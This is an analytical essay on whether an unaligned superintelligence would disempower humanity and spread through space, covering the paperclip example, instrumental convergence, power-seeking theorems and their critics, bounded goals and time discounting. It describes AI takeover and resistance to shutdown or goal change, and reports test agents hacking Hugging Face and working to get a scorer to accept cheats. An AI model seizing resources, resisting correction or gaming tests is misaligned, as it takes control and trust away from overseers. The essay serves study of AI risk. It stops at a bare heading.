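# Would an unaligned superintelligence fill the universe, and how could we tell?

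## The claim and the steps it depends on

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, from scientific creativity to social skill. The definition leaves open whether such an intellect would run on one computer, a network of them, or something else. Nobody has built one yet. Alignment is the task of giving an AI goals that its makers would endorse, and an unaligned superintelligence is one whose makers failed at that task. Some writers argue that it would take over the Earth and then spread to other stars and galaxies, turning all the matter it could reach into copies of whatever arrangement its goal favoured. They call this tiling, because the copies would cover space as tiles cover a floor.

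The usual example is an AI that makes paperclips. Suppose a company builds it to raise output, and its programmers mistakenly leave it with the single goal of having as many paperclips as possible. *Paperclip maximizer*, an old entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a web forum that has long debated AI risk, says that while the AI's abilities are roughly human, it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. Then it improves its own design, since a more capable AI can make more paperclips. It resists any attempt to change its goal, since an AI with a different goal would make fewer. People control the metal, the power stations and the off switch, so it takes these from them, and people do not survive. Once it has used up the Earth, it builds probes that can copy themselves from raw material and sends them to other stars, where each turns what it finds into paperclips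 and more probes.

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the AI's utility (the quantity it tries to make as large as possible) proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts. This goal gives the AI no reason to stop. Twice the matter yields twice the utility, so the billionth star is worth as much to the AI as the first. Few human wants work this way. Someone who needs paperclips, for example, has enough after a box or two.

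### How the example grew

Before the paperclip example, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom referred readers to a 2001 manuscript by Yudkowsky, who was already writing at length about how to build a "friendly" AI. Bostrom introduced the paperclip version in a 2003 paper, in which a mistake in designing an AI's goal leads it to transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

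It is unclear who first thought of the paperclip example. The old wiki entry credits Bostrom, while a later one, *Squiggle Maximizer*, credits a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky. More importantly, the two men drew different lessons from it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the makers aim at one goal, but the AI's internal processes leave it with another that looks arbitrary to a human, such as a liking for some tiny molecular shape. That is why the wiki changed the name from paperclips to squiggles. If Bostrom's mistake were the whole danger, careful specification would remove it. In Yudkowsky's version, we have to ask what sort of goals the process of building an AI produces, and whether filling galaxies would serve them.

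In a draft chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that had learned to value smiling faces might leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He was criticizing a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the scenario requires an AI clever enough to control a galaxy and too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. But an AI could know the difference and still have a goal that either would satisfy, and knowing that its makers meant human faces would give it no reason to care. Hibbard's stronger point is that even simple networks can learn to separate the two, so training need not produce so crude a goal. That bears on how likely such a goal is, but it does not show that the goal is incoherent.

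Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the paperclip example to a wide audience, and The Register (2015) reported its warning as the danger of "a universe composed of nothing but paperclips". The territory described in these passages grew from a solar system to a universe over thirteen years, but none of them contains an estimate of how far an AI could get.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were more careful about scale in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, says the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. Another page, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, calls it "very likely" that the consequences would extend beyond the planet, and adds that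 it does not matter how close such an AI could come to the limits of physics. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judged the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI, all of which are open questions. These questions concern events on Earth, so answering them would not settle what the AI would do next.

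### Disempowerment, spread and tiling

That gap is easy to miss in the paperclip story because one goal drives every stage. The story combines three claims. The first is disempowerment, which means that the AI takes control of the future away from humanity, by killing everyone or by gentler means. The second is spread, which means that the AI, or machines it sends out, leaves the solar system and keeps going. The third is tiling, which means that the AI fills the space it reaches with copies of one thing.

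A superintelligence could disempower humanity without spreading through space. In a footnote to *Existential Risks*, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely, and such an AI might do nothing else. Similarly, if the calculating device's only goal is to answer the question, it may have no use for a second solar system once it has the answer. For people on Earth, these outcomes would be as bad as the paperclip scenario, or nearly as bad, but the rest of the galaxy would be unaffected.

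Spread can also happen without tiling. An AI that cared mostly about its own safety might send probes everywhere to watch for threats and leave most of the matter where it was. An AI might also value variety. Or the spread might not be the work of a single agent. Bostrom cites work by the economist Robin Hanson on a race to colonize space, in which selection favours replicators that spend all their resources on sending out more probes. The result would be bleak, but it would be a crowd of competing types rather than a universe of paperclips. Even a single agent in charge of everything, which Bostrom calls a singleton, need not produce uniformity. He notes that a singleton could contain a highly diverse ecology of independent groups.

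Spread does not imply disempowerment either, since humans with a well-aligned AI might colonize the galaxies themselves. If we found a distant galaxy full of engineering through a telescope, we would have evidence of spread but would learn very little about whether the engineers' makers were still alive. Laboratory experiments on AI systems can provide evidence about disempowerment, but much less about spread.

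### Four further steps

Grant that someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and loses control of it. Four more things have to hold before galaxies turn into paperclips.

The AI must have a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. Yudkowsky's linear utility meets this condition by definition. The thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, suggests that many other goals would too. But an AI whose goal can be satisfied with a finite amount of matter might have little reason to spread through space.

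The superintelligence must have the physical means to spread. Bostrom lists self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 estimate that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the Milky Way in 650,000 to 2 million years. This is short by astronomical standards, since the Sun is 4.6 billion years old, about seven thousand times the lower figure.

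The expansion of space also limits travel between galaxies. Cosmologists use comoving distance to factor out this expansion, so two galaxies that move apart only because the space between them grows stay at the same comoving distance. Beyond a certain comoving distance, galaxies recede too fast for anything leaving Earth now to reach them. The part of the universe that anyone from Earth could colonize is therefore finite, as Bostrom noted in 2002, and "fill the universe" can at most mean filling that part.

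The copies must keep the goal. Bostrom (2003) argues that a superintelligence would not rationally change its top goal from X to Y if the change would make X less likely. He limits this to minds with a definite, explicit top goal, which he says humans may not have. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky made a similar point, that an AI can learn everything it needs to turn the world into paperclips without changing its goal. His correspondent Keith Henson had suggested that an AI that thought about what paperclips are for might move on to plastic, then to report covers, then to magnetic media. Henson seems to assume that the AI cares about holding papers together, but in the example its goal is only to make paperclips. Neither Bostrom's argument nor Yudkowsky's covers a change that no one chose, such as damage to a probe's instructions, which the probe would pass on to every probe it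 built.

The claim also requires that no rival stop the AI. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rivals, partly because he thought the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days. A jump that took years would leave more room for several AIs of comparable power and different goals, which might fight or divide the available resources. There may also be other expanding civilizations farther away, meaning anything that keeps spreading between galaxies, whether a species, its successors or an AI that replaced its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for other species, perhaps very far away. Distant rivals would limit how far an AI could expand without preventing its expansion, so this condition could be partly met.

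### How the probabilities combine

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.7 chance that the AI's goal rewards resources without limit, and a 0.6 chance of each remaining step: the AI has adequate means, its copies are faithful, and no rival stops it. The chance of the full claim is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.15, even though each step is more likely than not. This does not yet include the chance of disempowerment in the first place.

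Multiplying the chances of the steps is correct only if the steps are independent, meaning that learning that one holds would not change the chances of the others. That is implausible here, because an AI whose engineering is good enough to cross between galaxies is probably also good at correcting copying errors and beating rivals. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, very advanced technology is feasible, and means, copying and victory over rivals each have a chance of 0.9. In the second, it is not feasible, and each has a chance of 0.3. Each step still has an overall chance of 0.6, but the chance that all three hold is ½ × (0.9³ + 0.3³), or 0.378. With the 0.7 chance for the goal, the chance of the full claim rises to about 26 per cent.

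Dependence can also lower the probability of the full claim. If travel between galaxies is easy for an AI from Earth, it is easy for everyone else, and rivals become more likely. If the chances for means and copying stay as they were, but the chance of no rival is 0.3 where the technology is feasible and 0.9 where it is not, the probability of the full claim falls to 0.7 × ½ × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9), or about 11 per cent.

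The same four single-step chances are therefore compatible with an overall chance of 11, 15 or 26 per cent. The sound procedure is to estimate how likely each step is, given that all the earlier ones hold. Otherwise anyone can make a story look improbable by splitting it into more steps, since ten steps at 0.8 each multiply out to 11 per cent.

### Why the claim is hard to judge

Bostrom calls estimating the steps one by one the direct way of assessing such a risk. These estimates have little evidence to support them, because no superintelligence has ever escaped its makers' control and there is no past case to study. Existential risks are those that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom observes that trial and error is unworkable for such risks and that humanity has never yet witnessed such a disaster. A chance of 0.6 for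 faithful copying is a degree of belief, and we can't run repeated trials to replace it with an observed frequency.

Bostrom's indirect method starts from features of the world that anyone can check now. The most obvious is that we see no sign of other civilizations in the sky. Following Hanson, Bostrom infers from this that there is a Great Filter, meaning at least one extremely improbable step between an Earth-like planet and a civilization that visibly colonizes space. That step may be behind us, for instance at the origin of life, or ahead of us.

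Telescopes, however, can show only what lies in our past light cone, the places and times from which light could have reached us by now. If an AI set out 500 million years ago from a galaxy a billion light-years away, astronomers today see that galaxy as it was before the AI existed.

The evidence may also be subject to an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only places and times with observers get observed. Anders Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, illustrates the general problem with the bombers of the Second World War. Engineers counted the bullet holes on aircraft that had come back, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised them to put armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not returned.

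Sandberg gives a toy model in which a disaster strikes a planet with probability P and, if it strikes, leaves the planet uninhabitable with probability Q. Survivors who pool their records will estimate the rate of disasters at P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ), which is always lower than P. If the disaster strikes half of all planets and leaves nine in ten of those uninhabitable, the survivors find traces of it on one planet in eleven. For an AI that leaves no observers, Q equals 1, and survivors find no disasters in the records of their own planets, whatever P is. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this underestimate when we are the observers.

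## Why very different goals might all call for expansion

Nobody can say in advance what an unaligned superintelligence would want, so the argument that it would expand can't depend on a goal with an obvious use for other galaxies, such as maximizing paperclips. The argument comes mainly from two papers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, such as improving themselves, "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence and extended it to the colonization of the universe.

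Omohundro called these tendencies drives. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge, which the argument doesn't depend on. Most people have no drive to fill in a tax return. They do it because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of many other things they want.

### The argument in words

Bostrom separates final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an extremely intelligent AI could care about nothing except the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible and gives no reason to think such a goal is likely, but if it is true, we can't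 assume that a superintelligence would be kind just because it is intelligent.

The next premise is that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI whose final goal is to compute digits of pi can't compute any more of them if it stops running.

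He qualifies each item. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own, and he mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after attaching itself to a rock. Others dispute the list itself. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, for example, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

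Bostrom adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it and to act accordingly. This turns a claim about what would be useful to an agent into a prediction about what it will do.

The last part of the argument is about resources. People often want more than they need because they compete for status, but Bostrom thinks even an AI with no rivals would have reason to seek more computing power than it needs to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including faster thought, backup copies and defences. Getting more would also take less effort, because a single self-copying probe could start the whole process. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reasons to harvest other star systems, since it could build computers there to plan the best use of the planet and fortifications to protect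 it. Each further star would help less than the one before, but the AI would have a reason to continue as long as the next one helped at all and took almost no effort to harvest. Bostrom thinks it would stop only when the expansion of space had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

This conclusion depends heavily on expansion requiring "almost nothing". As the benefit of another star shrinks towards zero, so do the resources and risk that would be justified to get it. Bostrom grants that the conclusion may not hold for an AI that can't make probes with few resources, or for one that faces competitors of similar power. In a footnote he adds that a superintelligence unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it. Self-copying probes may be such a technology, because a probe whose goals had changed could come back as a rival. So an AI that wanted other stars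 only to protect its home would have to weigh that protection against the danger from the probes.

Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the chance of success by any amount, then acquiring an extra star promotes nearly every goal, but so do countless other actions, and an agent that can't do them all will choose the best.

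The same reasoning gives an AI a motive to hurry. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that an AI indifferent to life might burn the biosphere for energy, because a faster start would let it reach some extra galaxies before they receded too far. A critic replied under the post that killing humanity would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a faint preference for our survival could outweigh the gain. If that estimate is roughly right, nearly all the resources worth taking are beyond the Earth, and the resource argument explains why an AI would leave the planet much better than why it would destroy it.

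### Counting outcomes

Phrases like "a wide range of goals" suggest that we could count the goals that favour expansion. Suppose an AI must choose between staying at home for good, which leads to one outcome, and expanding, which lets it bring about any one of 99 others, each a different arrangement of the galaxies. Suppose also that its goal gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, drawn independently, with all values equally likely. Each of the 100 outcomes then has the same chance of being the one the AI values most, so there is a 99 in 100 chance that the AI must expand to get it.

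The difference in value is also large. The best of 99 such draws is worth 0.99 on average, while a single draw is worth 0.5. This difference comes from having 99 draws instead of one, not from any particular goal.

The count is wrong if the AI regards many of the outcomes as equivalent. Suppose that the 99 arrangements differ only in the colour of the paperclips, and the AI does not care about colour. It then values all 99 equally, and the chance that expansion is better falls to one half. If the arrangements instead fall into nine kinds, and the AI is indifferent between those of the same kind, the chance is nine in ten. The available galaxies are the same in both cases, but the AI's goal distinguishes more outcomes in the second. An AI that cares only about what happens in one laboratory, and can gain nothing there from outside resources, ranks all 100 outcomes equally. It would then not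 expand if launching probes had even a slight disadvantage.

The argument also fails if some outcomes are more likely than others to be what the AI values most. Suppose its makers train it well enough that there is an 80% chance it values staying at home above everything else. Expansion is then best in at most 20% of cases, whether there are 99 possible arrangements or a million. We can't assume that training worked on an unaligned superintelligence, but training can fail without making every possible goal equally likely.

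### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems based on this kind of counting in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate determines how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

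In Turner and colleagues' main example, the agent begins at a fork where it can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each side has two states where it might spend its time, and it can remain in either one on the right but only one on the left. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the best the agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws, and the left side falls in between.

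Those numbers depend on how we draw the rewards, so the theorems use a different notion of "most goals". We start with any reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible order. In this sense, most versions favour an action if at least as many favour it as oppose it. For example, suppose an agent that cares about its long-run average reward can remain forever in shutdown, in room A or in room B, and the rewards are 3, 1 and 0. Of the six ways to assign them, two give shutdown the 3, and in the other four the agent does better by staying active. So even if the original goal favours shutdown, most of its rearranged versions do not.

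Turner and colleagues prove that, at any discount rate, one action tends to be optimal over another if it leaves the agent with a copy of the other's options and possibly more, as long as the environment has the right symmetry. They admit that this condition is hard to satisfy. For agents that maximize long-run average reward, they prove results that apply more widely, including that optimal policies tend not to settle in any given state. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so these policies tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive could end up in thousands of others.

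*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) improves on the weak guarantee of "at least half". In a toy environment of the same kind, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearranged versions of a reward function. The paper suggests that in Pac-Man, as few as one reward function in a million may favour dying immediately.

The theorems therefore cover every reward function on the states of the model, including many that no one would write down. "Most" refers to a share of rearrangements, which is a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. They also limit their proofs to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They conjecture that such policies would accumulate resources at the expense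 of other agents if the agent values the distant future almost as much as the present.

We can nevertheless apply the reasoning to space. An AI that stays at home while galaxies drift out of reach permanently loses options, whereas one that spreads can still arrange those galaxies in many ways. If its goal gives those arrangements different rewards, most versions of the goal will favour spreading. But when we give each arrangement its own reward in the model, we assume that a superintelligence would care about distant galaxies, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

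### How strong the convergence is

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general framework. An agent moves through a decision tree, where its choices alternate with chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A goal can assign any value to each outcome but gives no reward for the states along the way. Tarsney models a random agent by drawing its goal from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of goals, and has zero chance of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally. The agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

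He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose we rank situations by the power they give an agent. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between two situations, is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1.

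How strong the convergence is depends on what we mean by more power. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra, then power is strictly convergent. An agent may still be only slightly more likely than chance to choose the more powerful situation, because it has no reason to prefer either if its favourite lottery is available in both. Absolute convergence requires the more powerful situation to widen the agent's choices in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever it wanted. Money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this requirement, though Tarsney says that treating them this way involves quite a bit of idealization.

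Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it a chance of 1 of avoiding the disaster, rather than 11/12. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/4 of getting that outcome, rather than 1/9. Both goals are consistent with our knowing nothing about which outcome the agent favours.

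Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would seek power if the attempt might fail. The tree with 100 outcomes gives an answer for a simple case. Suppose that expansion fails with probability p, and failure destroys the AI and is worth 0 to it. If values are independent and uniform, the share of goals that favour trying to expand is 0.99 × (1 − p). This is 99 per cent when there is no risk, about 50 per cent when p is 0.5, and about 10 per cent when p is 0.9.

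Other distributions give very different answers. If the AI would be satisfied with any of the 100 outcomes except one, then 99 times in 100 even the smallest risk will keep it from expanding. If it would be satisfied with only one of them, then 99 times in 100 it will accept any risk short of certain failure. We have no idea which outcome the AI prefers in any of these cases, so the difference comes from how easily it is satisfied.

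An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most agents that maximize expected utility to be tempted by such power, unless they already expect something very good without it or would have to give up too much to pursue it. In a world with many powerful agents, seeking power is risky and convergence is less useful for prediction.

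An AI that had defeated all opposition on Earth might have the whole reachable universe to itself, which seems to help the case for expansion. But if it could already get nearly everything it wanted on Earth, the additional power might be worth little to it.

### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this literature proves much less than it needs to. Agents may not pursue power even if it would help them achieve a wide range of goals, and those that do may not go so far as to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for existential risk requires that they would go that far, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

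A common way to close the gap is to argue that humanity will build misaligned AIs. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. Many known training failures involve simple systems and fall far short of supporting the argument. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave moral reasons.

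The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence because, as in the dispute over smiling faces, showing that the model can tell what people would object to doesn't show what its goal is. Thorstad's point about degrees is stronger, and defenders cannot answer it just by saying that most possible goals are bad.

They have a better reply, which does not assume random goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power-seeking often produces useful results, which training rewards. If developers punish the power-seeking they notice, they may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where no one is looking. This argument is good for kinds of power that are useful during training, such as access to accounts or extra computing time. It is weaker for galaxies, which no training task has rewarded an AI for acquiring. To seek them, the AI would have to extend a habit of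 gathering resources far beyond the situations in which it learned to do so.

Thorstad first objects to the theorems on the grounds that resisting shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity, since an AI with harmless aims might also resist shutdown. He then imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Defenders who accept this have an easy way to make AIs harmless. They could instead reply that a sophisticated AI would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what it will do from the number of states.

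The best reply is that we should count only differences that matter to the AI. This deals with Dreamland, as it did with the coloured paperclips. But it means we have to know something about the goal before we can count, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has and is not influenced by rearranged versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts gives a version of him that prefers robbery, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

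Turner and colleagues can reply that their result is what we should expect if we have no other information, and that good reward functions may be hard to specify. The strength of this reply depends on how training fails. The rearrangements are a reasonable way to represent our uncertainty if training leaves an AI with an essentially arbitrary goal, as in Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story. But if training gives the AI roughly the intended goal with some errors, most of the rearrangements describe AIs that nobody is likely to build.

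In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an AI's desires might be random but still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. Such an AI would have some bias towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and keeping more choices open. But in reply to critics, Gallow says that these biases can conflict, because a plan that leaves more choices open may also be less predictable, and he doesn't know which would be stronger. Sending probes to other galaxies seems to be such a case. It would open up many options, but damaged copies and unknown rivals would make the outcome harder to predict.

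Defenders can use Tarsney's result to reply that resources also reduce uncertainty, since more energy and computing power let an AI make almost any outcome more certain. This reply is convincing if the AI has no opponents and can keep control of its probes, but less so if expansion might start a conflict the AI could lose.

Thorstad's objection mainly targets the claim that AI would disempower humanity. It loses some force against the argument about galaxies, which begins after that has happened. An AI that has already seized the Earth probably lacks the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks, and settling empty galaxies would not require taking anything from anyone. But the AI might have taken over only to protect something small, in which case we could infer little from the takeover about whether it wanted more.

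### What present AI systems show

AI agents already sometimes seek access that nobody has given them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. He says they found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept such cheats. The incident supports the basic idea behind instrumental convergence, because it shows that AI agents can treat unauthorized access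 as a means to an end, and can cooperate to get it, without being told to. But the agents' efforts centred on a particular test, so the incident does not show that they valued access for its own sake or that agents with very different goals would have done the same. At least one agent judged the campaign malicious and declined to take part, according to a quotation in the LessWrong discussion of the report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks the central questions are what "motives" drove such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

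These incidents fall far short of a drive to settle galaxies. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test has no further use for the server once it has passed. Stronger evidence would be agents that kept gathering computing power after finishing their tasks, with nothing left to use it for. Even that would show only that they sought more of something that had been useful in training. To fill the reachable universe, an AI would have to keep acquiring matter for millions of years after any task its makers gave it had ended, and it would need a goal that another galaxy could still help it achieve.

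## Goals and minds that would stay at home

An AI would have little use for another galaxy if a small amount of matter satisfied its goal, if it cared only about the next few decades, or if it could give itself all the reward it wanted. It might also break down before it built a probe. Each possibility is a reason to expect the AI to stay near Earth, though none would make it safe for people. Defenders of the expansion argument have a reply to each, but some replies are much better than others.

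### Goals with a ceiling

A utility function is bounded if there is a level it can never exceed. For example, an AI that wants one paperclip to exist might have a utility of 1 if there is at least one and 0 if there are none. A second paperclip adds no utility, so the AI seems to have no reason to expand into space.

But an AI that maximizes expected utility can also gain by making it more likely that the paperclip exists. If it puts that probability at 99.9%, because its camera might be faulty or the object might not meet the specification, its expected utility is 0.999 and it can still gain 0.001. Bostrom makes this point about an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep testing them and collecting resources for more tests, as long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected utility. If the paperclips have to last, the AI must also guard them.

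The gain from each added precaution shrinks quickly. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) gives the formula. (The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations in a universe with room for many.) If each of n independent safeguards works with probability p, together they secure the outcome with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.9, three safeguards leave a one in a thousand chance of failure, and nine leave one in a billion. The AI would still add a tenth if doing so had no drawback, but it would again have to weigh the danger from self-copying probes. With nine safeguards in place, the AI should reject any plan that adds more than a one in a billion risk of losing the paperclip.

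The formula is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A thousand guards around the Sun would not help against an event that destroys the solar system, so an AI that wants its paperclip to last for billions of years has a good reason to put guards, or spare paperclips, around other stars. A few dozen stars far apart would probably protect against most such events. The AI would therefore have a reason to leave home, but little reason to fill galaxies.

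Some bounded goals give an agent no such reason to seek certainty. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on LessWrong, describes a satisficer that gets one unit of utility per paperclip and aims for an expected utility of 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it has reached its target and doesn't need to count them again.

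The post argues that such an AI might not stay a satisficer. A maximizer gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would, so becoming one is an easy way for a satisficer that can rewrite itself to reach its target. A commenter gives an example in which it would have to become a maximizer to do this. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will turn down the 9 and get 10, which raises her expectation to 9.

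Sally's case is unusual, and a satisficer that can already reach its target has no need to change. The bigger problem is that a satisficer is indifferent between all the plans that meet its target. One such plan may be to send a probe to every star. Another, as a different commenter warns, may be to build a helper that maximizes paperclips and keeps going after the target is met.

An AI could also have a goal that it would fail by producing too much. One commenter proposes a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This AI would not turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes research on a similar kind of agent, which tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a fixed target. These goals avoid the problem of certainty because they concern an expectation.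 An AI whose goal was exactly ten paperclips could never be quite sure it had counted correctly, but one whose goal was an expected number of ten would only have to consult its own estimate. Further checks might move that estimate away from ten, so an AI that had to keep its expectation on target forever might blind itself or switch itself off to stop new information from arriving.

A goal with a deadline would also keep an AI at home. If the AI cares only whether a paperclip exists at noon on Friday, nothing a probe does around another star can help.

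### Goals that favour the near future

An AI might care less about a result the longer it has to wait for it. Under exponential discounting, each year of delay reduces the value of a result by the same percentage. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and at a discount rate of 1% a year, a result that far off keeps about 66% of its value. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so even at half the speed of light the journey would take about 5 million years. After that delay, the fraction of the value that remains, written as a decimal, has more than 21,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

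Andromeda's size can't make up for this. It has perhaps a trillion stars, but at a discount rate of 1% a year, the AI would value a trillion stars no more than one star it could have about 2,800 years sooner.

Defenders can reply that no single AI has to value the whole journey. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of utility to send a probe, and the star it settles yields 2 units after 42 years. The AI values those 2 units at about 1.3 today, so it sends the probe. When the probe arrives, the copy on board faces the same choice about the next star and sends another probe. The copies would cover 50,000 light-years in about 12,000 hops of 4.2 light-years each, although the first AI placed almost no value on anything even 100 light-years away.

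As Bostrom observed, exponential discounting reduces the value of the resources spent on a later probe and of those it will bring in by the same factor. So if the first hop was worth making, the ten-thousandth is too, whether the copies discount from their own arrival or from the first launch.

This reply works only if each AI values what happens at the next star for its own sake. If it cares only about what happens at home, it has to get something back from the star. Matter returning at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 84 years after the launch and keep about 43% of its value. The reply also depends on there being a next star within easy reach, and there are few between galaxies. An AI with a discount rate of 1% a year might therefore fill the Milky Way and never try to reach Andromeda, unless sending the probe used none of its resources. For a benefit 5 million years away to keep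 half its value, the rate would have to be about 0.000014% a year.

Other kinds of discounting are much less severe over long periods. Vallstrom notes that humans, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, which means that each extra year matters less as the delay grows. In the standard formula, a payoff t years away keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value. If k is 0.01, a payoff at the nearest star keeps about 70% of its value, close to the exponential figure, but one in Andromeda keeps one part in 50,000. A trillion stars there would be worth as much as 20 million stars now. So we would need to know how an AI discounted the future, not just that it did, to conclude that it would stay in its own galaxy.

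### AIs that reward themselves

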